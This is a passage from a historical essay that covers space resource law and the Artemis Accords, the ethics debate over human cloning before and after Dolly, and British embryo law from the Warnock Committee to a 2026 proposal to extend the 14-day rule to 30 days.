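Aldo Armando Cocca, an Argentine lawyer, is the best example of an early writer who later helped to draft a treaty. He spoke on space law at the rocket societies' congress in Innsbruck in 1954 and later represented his country on the UN committee. In 1970 Argentina submitted his draft agreement, which treated the Moon's natural resources as the common heritage of mankind. R. A. Smith had used almost the same words in 1949, but Cocca could put them before governments.

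The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, with common heritage as its central principle. Countries that joined would set up an international system to manage mining once it was about to become feasible, and would share the benefits fairly. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Cocca's idea was more clearly adopted than anything Mandl wrote, but it went into the least successful of the five UN space treaties.

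The 1967 treaty does not mention mining. If a company digs ice out of a crater on the Moon to make rocket fuel, its government cannot claim the crater, but it is less clear whether the company owns the ice. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets American companies own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar ones. Supporters compare the company with a fishing crew, which owns its catch although nobody owns the high seas. The comparison is imperfect because ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. If only a few craters have good ice, the first company to arrive could take most of it without claiming the ground.

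In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories agree that mining is not in itself a national claim. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. More than fifty countries have now signed, but not Russia or China. Posey (2025), in *The Aftermath of the Artemis Accords*, objects that the Accords reinforce a privatised, first-come, first-served system, contrary to poorer countries' view that space is a commons.

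Some governments have tried to support both approaches. Australia belongs to the Moon Agreement and was among the first to sign the Accords. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 but left the Moon Agreement in January 2024.

The American approach to mining resembles what McDougal and Lipson recommended in the 1950s, which was to act, let others respond, and allow a custom to develop. Free passage became law quickly because no government objected to Sputnik. But Russian officials have openly criticised the American position on mining, and a custom that a major space power disputes will be harder to establish.

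Governments have not made another general space treaty since 1979. Doyle points to the size of the UN committee, which decides only when nobody objects. It grew from 28 members in 1961 to 69 in 2007 and now has more than a hundred. Van Eijk doubts that size is the main obstacle, since in an average year since 2009 about a fifth of the members have been absent and another quarter or so have said nothing. On this view, a few powerful countries see no need for more rules and can use the consensus rule to block them. The Moon Agreement supports van Eijk, because the committee agreed on the text and the space powers then declined to join.

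Even restating the old rules has become difficult. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution calling on countries to obey the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and Russia vetoed it in April 2024. A working group of the UN committee is trying to agree by 2027 on nonbinding principles for mining.

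## The ethics of human cloning before and after Dolly, 1963–2005

The biologists, theologians and philosophers who first argued about cloning people did most of their writing between 1963 and 1974. The first clone of an adult mammal, a sheep called Dolly, did not make the news until February 1997, and nobody has yet produced a cloned person. Space lawyers had a shorter wait, learning within about fifteen years of Sputnik which of their proposals governments would adopt.

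### What biologists had done with frogs

Almost every cell in an animal's body contains a full set of its chromosomes, which carry its genes. A human skin cell has 46. An egg or a sperm has 23, so the two together make a full set. Nuclear transfer gives an egg a full set without any sperm:

1. A biologist takes an unfertilised egg and removes or destroys its nucleus, the compartment that holds the chromosomes.
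2. She puts in the nucleus of a body cell from the animal she wants to copy.
3. She stimulates the egg, for instance with an electric current, so that it divides as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. If the animal is a mammal, she places the embryo in a female's uterus to develop until birth.

The clone is a younger identical twin of the animal that supplied the body cell, except for a few genes outside the nucleus, which come from the egg. Biologists started with frogs, whose eggs are large and develop in water, so they do not need to be implanted in a womb.

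At first nobody knew whether an animal could be cloned from a specialised cell. An intestinal cell uses different genes from a skin cell, and it might have lost the genes it doesn't use or switched them off for good. In 1938 the German embryologist Hans Spemann suggested putting the nucleus of a specialised cell into an egg, but he did not know how to do it. In 1952 Robert Briggs and Thomas King grew tadpoles from the nuclei of very early frog embryos, but had much less success with older ones. In 1962 the British biologist John Gurdon reported transferring nuclei from the intestinal cells of tadpoles. Fewer than two per cent of his transfers produced normal tadpoles, but some of the animals he produced this way grew into fertile adults.

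By the late 1960s, biologists knew that the nucleus of a specialised amphibian cell could direct the development of a new animal, at least if the cell came from a young donor. Nobody had grown an adult frog from an adult's cell. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report for a committee of the US House of Representatives, reported that nobody had extended the technique to mammals.

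### Copying excellent people

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane raised the prospect of human cloning at a London conference whose papers appeared in 1963. He wanted to clone people of proven ability, mostly after the age of fifty, when others could judge their achievements. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* quotes him as saying this could "raise the possibility of human achievement dramatically". He also expected people to choose some of the wrong candidates at first.

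The American geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg gave the idea scientific credibility in a 1966 article in *The American Naturalist*. He saw no sign of "any particular difficulty" in cloning mammals or people, and predicted "little delay between demonstration and use". He suggested "tempered clonality", in which cloning would preserve successful combinations of genes while sexual reproduction kept producing new ones. People could then find out whether a second Einstein would outdo the first. He also speculated that clones would understand one another easily because their brains would be similar, which would help older clones teach younger ones.

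Lederberg also had reservations about human cloning. He asked whether anyone could in good conscience attempt it for the first time, and he feared that policy would follow "the accidents of the first advertised examples" instead of principles that people had debated.

Joseph Fletcher, an American ethicist who had trained as an Episcopal priest, had fewer doubts. He judged actions by their consequences and called leaving a child's genes to chance "genetic roulette". He considered laboratory reproduction "radically human" because people chose and designed it. In *The Ethics of Genetic Control* (1974) he wrote that cloning could avoid genetic disease, get around sterility, fix a child's sex in advance and preserve family likenesses, so "the real moral question is when and why". In 1971 he had said he would even vote for cloning soldiers and scientists if a free society needed them to resist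 tyrants who were doing the same.

### Experiments on the unborn and the right to ignorance

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, replied in *Fabricated Man* (1970). He feared that cloning would require someone to direct other people's breeding and would separate having children from the love between husband and wife. He also thought it sinful for people to try to create themselves. His most practical objection was that doctors cannot learn whether cloning is safe for people without making cloned children, the first of whom would suffer from any mistakes. Animal tests would reduce this danger but not remove it. The children could not have agreed to take part, and they were not ill beforehand, so nobody could justify the risk as a treatment.

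Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist, made a similar argument in 1971 against in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The next year, in "Making Babies", he discussed IVF and cloning together and asked whether people who tampered with their own origins were creating "a new conception of what it means to be human".

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published the most original objection in 1974. He argued that a clone would be worse off than an ordinary identical twin, even though both share their genes with someone else. Ordinary twins start life together, so neither can look at the other to see how a person with these genes turns out.

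Suppose a couple clone the wife's father, a concert pianist who became an alcoholic at forty and died at fifty. By fifteen, the clone has heard about his gift and watched his mother grow anxious whenever he accepts a glass of wine. He will feel that he is wasting a talent if he gives up the piano and repeating somebody else's life if he keeps playing. Jonas argued for what he called a right to ignorance, because he thought people need to be ignorant of such things to become themselves freely. The argument does not depend on genes fixing anyone's fate, since the boy is in trouble if he and his family merely believe that they do.

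James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was more worried about who would decide. He told Congress in 1971 that cloning was "a decision not for the scientists at all" and called for national and international committees to discuss it. He said that unless people thought about it then, their chance of a free choice would one day "suddenly be gone". He made the same case to the public that year in *The Atlantic* article "Moving Toward the Clonal Man".

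Congress took some notice. Lederberg and Kass advised on the Congressional Research Service's report, which reprinted one article each by Fletcher and Kass. James McCullough, who wrote the report, observed that the loudest critics of genetic engineering were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and the general public had not yet joined them in any organised way. Callahan (1998), in *Cloning*, recalls that articles and book chapters on the subject appeared for about five years in the early 1970s. Daniel Callahan saw this up close as a co-founder of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute.

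### Impossible mammals

Interest declined after 1974, and a hoax made the subject look foolish. In 1978 the science writer David Rorvik published *In His Image*, which claimed that he had helped a millionaire called Max clone himself. Congress held a hearing, at which Briggs, who had cloned the first frogs, testified that cloning a man or any other animal "may, in fact, never occur". Watson, who had been so worried about cloning in 1971, now said that certainly no man would be cloned "in any of our lifetimes", and that he could not predict when anyone would clone even a mouse. A court declared the book a hoax in 1981.

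That year Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe announced that they had cloned mice from the cells of embryos. James McGrath and Davor Solter, in Philadelphia, tried to do the same and failed. Some nuclei from two-cell embryos supported a few days' development in a new egg, but nuclei from four-cell or later embryos did not. McGrath and Solter concluded in *Science* in 1984 that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

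Their results in mice were correct, but they were wrong to generalise to other mammals. A mouse embryo begins to use its own genes at the two-cell stage, which gives a transplanted nucleus very little time to adjust. A sheep embryo starts several divisions later. In 1986 Steen Willadsen, a Danish scientist in Cambridge, reported cloning lambs from eight-cell embryos. For the next ten years, agricultural researchers routinely cloned sheep and cattle from embryo cells.

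Few bioethicists read livestock journals. A US presidential commission left cloning out of its 1982 report on genetic engineering. Interest in the ethics of cloning revived once, briefly, after researchers at George Washington University split human embryos to make identical ones in 1993, and the bioethicists John Robertson and Ruth Macklin wrote about the ethics the following year. Also in 1994, an expert panel on embryo research remarked in a footnote that popular notions of cloning had "more to do with cultural fantasies than actual scientific experiments".

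Scientists' assurances therefore help to explain the neglect, but they cannot explain why it outlasted Willadsen's lambs.

### Ninety days

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Introduction* to its report on cloning dates the change to 23 February 1997, when *The Observer* broke the news of Dolly. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned her using the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult ewe. The day after the story appeared, President Clinton asked the commission, a recently appointed panel of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, to report on human cloning within ninety days.

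The commission held its first hearing on 13 March, seventeen days after Clinton's request. *The Ethics of Cloning* (Pollner, 1997) describes the witnesses as "hastily gathered". The commission sent its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), to the president on 9 June, about two weeks late. With so little time, it had good reason to use existing work.

The commission used the theologians most. It asked Courtney Campbell, a philosopher at Oregon State University, to review religious writing on cloning since the mid-1960s. In the resulting paper, *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning*, Campbell called the world that Fletcher and Ramsey had imagined "remarkably prescient". He showed that the Protestant theologian Allen Verhey was relying on Ramsey's arguments in 1997, and that another witness, Gilbert Meilaender, echoed Ramsey and Jonas in saying that medical progress is optional. The commission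 based its own chapter, *Religious Perspectives*, largely on Campbell's paper and set out all five of Ramsey's objections there.

The chapter on secular ethics, *Ethical Considerations*, draws much less on the early debate. Of the thirty works it lists, only Jonas's book comes from the cloning literature of 1963 to 1974. The commission explained his right to ignorance at length, then objected that such harms were speculative, since a clone might not feel constrained. It also questioned whether anyone violates a person's rights merely because that person is likely to hold a false belief about genes.

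Kass was the main person connecting the two debates. He testified that cloning would turn human beings into "another one of the man made things", and that repugnance can carry a wisdom that people cannot put into words. Macklin answered the next day that people notoriously disagree in their moral intuitions, and that a "supposed affront to the dignity of the human species" was a flimsy reason to block research.

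In *Recommendations of the Commission*, the commission reached a consensus on one point, that nobody should yet try to create a child by cloning because the method was unsafe. It asked Congress for a ban that would lapse after three to five years unless renewed, and left the other moral questions for public discussion.

The safety argument relied on Wilmut's figures. His team made 277 embryos, placed 29 of them in ewes and got one lamb. At that rate, a clinic that wanted ten cloned children would have to make 2,770 embryos and transfer 290 of them into women. If each donor supplied ten eggs, the clinic would need at least 277 donors. Most of the transfers would fail, some late in pregnancy, and a child who survived might have severe abnormalities.

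People could reject such odds without having read Ramsey. Wilmut told Congress in March that similar experiments on people would be "totally unacceptable", and the commission could appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The commission would almost certainly have made the same central recommendation even if nobody had written about cloning before 1997.

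Ramsey's argument would have supported a different recommendation, a permanent ban, because he thought the first cloned children would always be subjects of an experiment they had not agreed to, however well the animal tests went. The commission thought the danger might one day become acceptable. It warned that demanding an absolute guarantee of safety would stop nearly every new treatment, including those for infertility.

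Critics complained that the commission had avoided the harder questions. Pimple (1998), in *The Ethics of Human Cloning and the Fate of Science*, reports that Senator Christopher Bond had wanted a statement that cloning was "wrong, period". Pat Mooney of the campaign group RAFI (now the ETC Group) objected that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety.

### Callahan's claim

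After Dolly, Callahan said that people had already anticipated and discussed all of the arguments about cloning in the 1970s. The New Atlantis, which quotes him, calls this "not altogether implausible". Readers can check his claim against the commission's chapters.

| Argument in 1997 | Earlier version | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempts would endanger children who cannot consent | Ramsey, 1970 | Dolly supplied a failure rate |
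| Parents would be making a product | Ramsey, 1970; Kass, 1972 | Little |
| The clone would live in the shadow of an earlier life | Jonas, 1974 | Joel Feinberg had defended a child's "right to an open future" in 1980, without discussing cloning |
| Cloning would encourage breeding programmes | Ramsey, 1970, against Haldane and Lederberg | Little |
| Adults should be free to choose how they reproduce | Fletcher, 1971 and 1974 | Robertson had turned this into a detailed legal argument |
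| Cloning cannot harm a child who would otherwise not exist | None among these authors | The philosopher Derek Parfit had analysed the problem in 1984 |

The last argument is the clearest exception to Callahan's claim. Suppose a cloned girl has a weak heart because of the procedure. If her parents had refused to clone, she would never have existed, so it seems they have not harmed her as long as her life is worth living. Robertson used this reasoning before the commission to argue that cloning could count as an experiment for the child's benefit. The commission replied that this reasoning would excuse almost any suffering, and noted that Parfit himself rejected the conclusion. He thought parents have a strong reason to have a different, healthier child if they can.

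Ruth Chadwick had already discussed this argument in connection with cloning in 1982, so some of the work the commission used came from the years when the subject was neglected. Feinberg and Parfit had been writing about children and future people in general. The commission also drew on a 1996 book on democracy by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson for a test of when government may restrict liberty on moral grounds.

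Callahan was therefore mostly right about why people supported or opposed cloning, and wrong about some of the tools they used to argue. It is harder to say whether this reflects well on the early authors. A moral argument can go unchanged for 25 years and still be sound, and Campbell took the persistence of the same religious values as a sign of their strength. Kass was gloomier, and in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) he mourned the loss of Ramsey, Jonas and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky from the debate and complained of the "moral fatigue" of headlines that joked about sheep.

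Some people had forgotten the earlier arguments. Pimple called the fear for a clone's identity "an empty worry", because identical twins are clones and are still distinct people. He added that the danger would be even smaller for a clone, who would grow up a generation later than the donor. Jonas had argued in 1974 that this same gap made cloning worse than twinning. Jonas may have been wrong, but Pimple did not answer his argument.

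People debating cloning had also missed a chance to learn from IVF. In 1972 the journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on placing IVF embryos in women. After the first IVF baby was born safely in 1978, doctors used the technique to help many thousands of couples have healthy children, and by 1998 Pimple wrote that objections to artificial reproduction had "very little bite". This was some evidence that people exaggerate the harm of a new way of having children, although IVF had never been as dangerous to the child as cloning looked in 1997.

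Researchers could have tested other fears too. Ramsey and Kass worried about children with confusing family ties, and many such children, conceived with donated eggs or sperm, grew up during the 1980s. Yet the commission could say only that there was no evidence of harm and that nobody had studied the matter carefully. In *Reflections on Human Cloning* (1997), Nancy Duff, a theologian at Princeton, urged the commission to support research on twins and on the children of anonymous donors. She also rejected Ramsey's fear that cloning would weaken the bond between husbands and wives.

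The early work saved the commission time and gave it a fair account of the disagreement. It had done little to reduce that disagreement, partly because scholars kept refining principles when they could have been collecting evidence.

### A ban that nearly everyone wanted

The Clinton administration drafted a bill based on the commission's recommendations. A version in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council would have required the commission to review the science and the ethics again within four and a half years. Congress did not pass the bill. Early in 1998 Senator Bond and two colleagues proposed a permanent ban that would also have covered making cloned embryos for research. Nearly every senator opposed cloning babies, but many wanted to protect the research, and their bill failed.

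In November 1998 two American teams announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Scientists hoped to create a cloned embryo from a patient's cell, let it develop for a few days and extract stem cells that the patient's body would accept. The early authors had written mainly about cloned children, and the commission had set aside embryo research because others had covered it. After the 1998 announcement, embryo research was the main obstacle to a law on cloning.

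On 31 July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, but the Senate did not pass the ban. Kass had urged such a ban in testimony to Congress, telling members that once laboratories made cloned embryos "the eugenic revolution will have begun". *Preventing a Brave New World*, the essay he submitted with his testimony, argued for acting immediately.

President George W. Bush then chose Kass to lead a new President's Council on Bioethics, almost thirty years after "Making Babies". This is the strongest example of the early cloning debate having a later influence, though the influence came more through the author than through the text. The council's *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) went much further than the 1997 report. All the members wanted to ban cloning to produce children, and the report objected that even if it became safe, it would be a kind of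 manufacture that would confuse a child's identity and family ties. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, while seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

Kass surely shaped the report, since a council under Macklin or Robertson would have written a very different one, but he had little effect on the law. Thirteen years later, The New Atlantis' *Recommendations* (2015) was still calling on Congress to prohibit cloning. Congress still has not done so, although several states have.

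The American dispute recurred at the United Nations. Hardly any government defended cloning to produce children, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning as well. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration asking countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, which already had a law on embryos, and other countries that allowed research cloning could interpret "inasmuch as" as exempting their research.

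Members of the Council of Europe, a smaller group, had done better by keeping to the point on which they agreed. In January 1998 they signed a protocol that forbids creating a person genetically identical to another, and it binds the countries that have ratified it.

### No cloned person by 2026

No one has presented good evidence of a cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced a birth in December 2002 but never allowed a genetic test. The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* quotes the biologist Lee Silver, who told a reporter the year after Dolly made the news that in six years people would be asking him about the first human clone. He was wrong, as Lederberg had been in expecting only a short delay between demonstration and use. Watson, who died in 2025, was right that nobody would clone a man in his lifetime.

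Scientists have come closer to cloning a person. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and destroyed them to obtain stem cells. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Then and Now* counted 85 newspaper articles mentioning human cloning in the following week, compared with 208 in the first week after the news of Dolly. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys, the only survivors from 79 embryos placed in 21 females. They were cloned from the cells of a fetus. Two more monkeys, cloned from an adult's cells, died soon after birth.

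Results like these make it difficult to say how much the moral arguments contributed to the absence of human clones. Laws and professional disapproval have probably deterred some fertility doctors, several of whom announced around 2001 that they planned to clone people. But infertile couples usually have safer alternatives. Since 2007, researchers have also been able to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without making an embryo, which removed much of the reason to improve cloning with human eggs.

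## British embryo law drafted ahead of the science, 1982–2026

When Dolly made the news in 1997, Britain already had a law on human embryos, including a clause meant to prevent cloning. The law grew out of a committee the government set up in July 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee, and its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and the biologist Anne McLaren.

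The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) came too late to prepare for IVF, but it was early on two related subjects, cloning people and keeping human embryos alive for weeks in a laboratory. The committee decided to "react only to what we knew, and what we could realistically foresee". Parliament turned its work into law in 1990. The time limit on keeping embryos is still in force, but the clause on cloning failed because it described the wrong technique.

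### Choosing a day

IVF often produces more embryos than a couple needs, and the committee had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) uses the committee's files to reconstruct the meeting of 9 November 1983, which dealt only with this question. Members began with a count of the letters received so far. Eight supported IVF and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Warnock had told the committee's staff that she had no personal objection to experiments at any stage, but she accepted that public feeling would require a limit.

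The committee declined to say when life begins and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Three members thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. Most of the others thought an embryo deserved some respect, which the benefits of research could outweigh. That view does not imply a time limit on research at any particular day, and the committee admitted that no stage of development matters more than another. But it held that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety", and it had several limits to choose from.

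| Days after fertilisation | Who suggested it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Some groups that gave evidence | The embryo begins to implant in the womb |
| 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians | Implantation ends |
| 14 | British Medical Association | The primitive streak is about to form |
| 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | Early neural development begins |
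| 22 to 23 | People concerned only with whether an embryo can feel pain | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord begins to close |

The primitive streak is a heap of cells that appears at one end of a flat disc inside the embryo around the fourteenth or fifteenth day. Most of the cells present before then will become the placenta and membranes, and only the disc can become a fetus. The streak shows where the body will form. An embryo with two streaks can become identical twins, and one without a streak cannot become a baby. Supporters of the limit therefore said that the streak marks the beginning of an individual.

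Warnock wanted the law to include a limit in days, which anyone can count, and not to depend on the streak alone. In a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, she said that another scientist might come up with a more important stage, or somebody might claim that a particular embryo was developing late.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and assumes that this happens within 14 days of mixing the egg and sperm, not counting time in a freezer. If a scientist mixes them on 1 March, she has to stop by the end of 14 March, or 19 March if she freezes the embryo for five days. If she sees a streak on the thirteenth day, she has to stop then. An inspector can check most of this from the scientist's notebook.

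The 14-day limit predated the committee. An ethics board advising the US health department had proposed it in 1979, and according to the committee's minutes for December 1983, some members thought scientists already widely accepted it. Britain would probably have chosen a similar limit without Warnock or McLaren.

### A limit nobody could reach

In 1984 no embryologist could keep a human embryo alive outside the body long enough to break the rule. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) puts the longest anyone could manage at about seven days for most of the rule's history, half the 14-day limit. A lawyer's 2016 comment for PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, gives only five or six days.

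The committee's staff warned in a paper for the November meeting that a technological breakthrough could overturn the reasons for any limit based on how long embryos survived. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous" for this reason. The committee needed grounds that would still apply once embryos lived longer, and found them in McLaren's account of the streak.

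The 14-day limit stopped no experiments, but it may have kept embryo research legal in Britain. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and their allies spent the next five years explaining how an embryo differs before and after the primitive streak appears, and in April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. Germany passed a law forbidding embryo research the same year.

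Franklin credits the limit, and the way Warnock and McLaren argued for it, with making Britain's permissive system possible. The votes are consistent with this but do not prove it, because patients' groups also campaigned hard and doctors in 1990 could point to a new way of testing IVF embryos for inherited disease. The American experience suggests that the limit alone had little effect. The United States had the same proposal five years earlier but never put it into federal law and continued to deny federal money to embryo research.

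### The wrong kind of egg

The committee knew of two ways to clone a person. A scientist could split an early embryo, as people had already done with animals, or replace the nucleus of a fertilised egg with one from an adult, which the report called nucleus substitution. The committee regarded such techniques as "purely speculative" and thought the controls it proposed would be enough to prevent them.

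Parliament added a specific ban in section 3(3)(d) of the 1990 Act, which prohibited "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with one taken from a person or another embryo. This wording fitted the mouse experiments of the early 1980s, which used fertilised eggs. But the cloned frogs, Willadsen's lambs of 1986 and later Dolly all came from unfertilised eggs, which are not embryos, so the ban did not cover the technique that worked. The drafters could have learned about that technique from research published four years before the Act.

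The government still had a second safeguard. Nobody could create or keep a human embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created, and the HFEA would refuse to license the cloning of a baby. This safeguard worked only if a cloned embryo counted as an embryo under the Act, but the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation.

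Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, a British anti-abortion party, took the government to court over whether the Act covered cloned embryos. Parliament had widened the permitted purposes of embryo research in January 2001, which opened the way to cloning embryos for stem cells. If cloned embryos fell outside the Act, the HFEA could not license this research, and Parliament would have to consider cloning afresh.

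Government lawyers asked the High Court to read the definition of an embryo as requiring complete fertilisation only for embryos made by fertilisation. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane refused, ruling in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* that fertilisation was an essential part of the definition. Opponents of cloning had won the case, but the ruling left cloning unregulated, so a doctor could legally have made a cloned embryo and put it in a woman without anyone's permission.

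Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not restrict research, so scientists could still make cloned embryos without a licence as long as they did not try to produce a baby.

The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's decision on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003. Lord Bingham explained that Parliament had meant to control all live human embryos outside the body. It had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to make one, and the phrase only settled how early the controls began. He said that judges could not apply a law about dogs to cats, but they could apply it to an animal that people had not thought of as a dog when Parliament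 passed the law and now did. According to the summary of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn similarly said that judges should generally treat an Act as "always speaking" and apply it to present conditions.

Quintavalle also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, section 3(3)(d) banned making them. The judges rejected this because the clause referred to the nucleus of an embryo's cell, and the nucleus in question came from an egg. They had therefore read the definition according to its purpose but the ban according to its exact words. The difference is defensible because extending the definition brought cloned embryos under a regulator, while extending the ban would have outlawed research that Parliament had never discussed.

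PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* describes the relief of legislators and scientists, and treats the case as a precedent for other laws that science has overtaken. The faulty drafting did little practical damage, because nobody knew how to clone a person in 2001 and the gap in the law lasted less than three weeks for babies and about two months for research. It could have been much more serious if the technique had been ready.

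### Time, outcome and method

The cloning ban failed because it named a method. A ban on the result would have been harder to get around.

| Way of making a genetic copy | 1990 ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus | Ban on creating a person with the same genes as another |
|---|---|---|
| Put an adult's nucleus into a fertilised egg | Covered | Covered |
| Put an adult's nucleus into an unfertilised egg, as with Dolly | Not covered | Covered |
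| Split an early embryo in two | Not covered | Covered |

After Dolly had shown the weakness of banning particular cloning techniques, the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol banned the result, the creation of a human being genetically identical to another. It still had to define "genetically identical" as having the same genes in the nucleus, because a clone can get a few other genes from the egg.

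A ban on a method can also block work that lawmakers did not mean to stop. Scientists in Newcastle wanted to move nuclear material between newly fertilised eggs so that women could avoid passing on certain inherited diseases. The technique does not copy anybody, but section 3(3)(d) cast doubt on whether it was legal. A ban on a result can also be too broad if the result is sometimes harmless. Splitting an embryo to improve an infertile couple's chances might give them identical twins, which also occur naturally, yet the protocol would forbid it.

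The committee thought ectogenesis, the growing of a baby entirely outside the body, was too far off to predict. The 14-day limit covered it anyway, because the limit does not specify a method or a result. The members did not need to know what an artificial womb would look like, since any such machine would have to keep an embryo past the fourteenth day.

Even so, part of the limit depended on how the embryo was made. It ran from "the day when the gametes are mixed". Cloning does not mix gametes (eggs and sperm), so the limit had no starting day for a cloned embryo. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 corrected this by counting from when the process of creating the embryo begins. It also dropped section 3(3)(d) and replaced the emergency law of 2001 with a list of what doctors may place in a woman. In general, an embryo qualifies only if it comes from an ordinary egg and sperm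 and nobody has altered its genes. A clone made from a body cell does not qualify, whatever kind of egg is used.

### The thirteenth day

In 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York, reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The embryos attached to the dish and kept organising their cells without maternal tissue. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the streak formed. The Cambridge team had to obey British law, but the New York team followed only an international norm. Its decision to stop is the best evidence that the 14-day limit influenced scientists outside Britain. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that by then almost every country that specifically permitted embryo research used some version of the limit.

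The 14-day rule first constrained research 32 years after the committee proposed it, and scientists soon asked for more time. Three years later, teams in China kept monkey embryos alive for about 20 days. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion in each country and suggested that special committees could consider individual projects where the public and the law allowed it. The change had no effect on British law.

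### Objections to the limit

The oldest complaint about the 14-day limit is that it is arbitrary. An embryo changes little between the fourteenth day and the fifteenth, and Warnock never claimed otherwise. She answered that the law still has to set a limit somewhere in a gradual process, much as a country has to choose a voting age although nobody matures overnight. This is a good reason to have a fixed day, but it would support day 13 or day 20 equally well.

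The argument that an embryo is not yet an individual while it can still split into twins is meant to justify a limit near day 14, but it is weaker than it looks. A flatworm cut in half can become two flatworms, but that does not mean there was no individual worm before. People who think an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation therefore have no reason to change their minds because of the primitive streak. For people who think an embryo's moral importance grows gradually, the streak is one sensible marker among several.

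The three members who opposed all research predicted in 1984 that "limitations on the time and type of research would be eroded". They were right about the type. Parliament first allowed research mainly on infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease, then added other serious diseases in 2001 and embryos combining human and animal material in 2008. Their prediction about time has so far been wrong, since the limit has not changed in its 36 years as law, though it was under no real pressure for the first 26.

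Anna Smajdor, an ethicist in Oslo, thinks this history shows that the limit may never have been a moral constraint. She suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that it was "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She argues that scientists accepted the rule when it didn't restrict their work and called for its removal once it did. The archives partly support her view, because Warnock did want a limit to reassure the public. But a limit that reassures the public can also be useful, and this one has kept scientists from growing embryos for longer while people argue over whether they should.

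Scientists who want a later limit point to what they could learn. Greely's proposal would instead let laboratory embryos fill a gap in supply, because embryos from the first four or five weeks are very hard to obtain from miscarriages and abortions. Opponents of an immediate change reply that researchers still have much to learn about the first 14 days. The HFEA acknowledged this argument but found that, on balance, there was a case for an extension, and it recommended one to the government in 2024.

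### Thirty days

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. This would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and how the organs begin to form, which might help to explain miscarriages and some disabilities. To go beyond 14 days, they would have to justify a limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce. The most permissive of the precise limits in Warnock's report would have allowed 22 or 23 days, about a week less than the new proposal.

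LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Right to Life UK, objects that an embryo's heart has normally begun to beat by about day 28. It adds that 97 per cent of the 4,563 members of the public who answered an HFEA consultation opposed a related change. That is weak evidence of what most people think of a 30-day limit, because respondents to such consultations are self-selected and the question was about making the law easier to amend. The statement's better point is that the Nuffield Council did not ask participants in its own public discussions to vote on 30 days, and that many of them saw the existing rule as a good basis for public trust.

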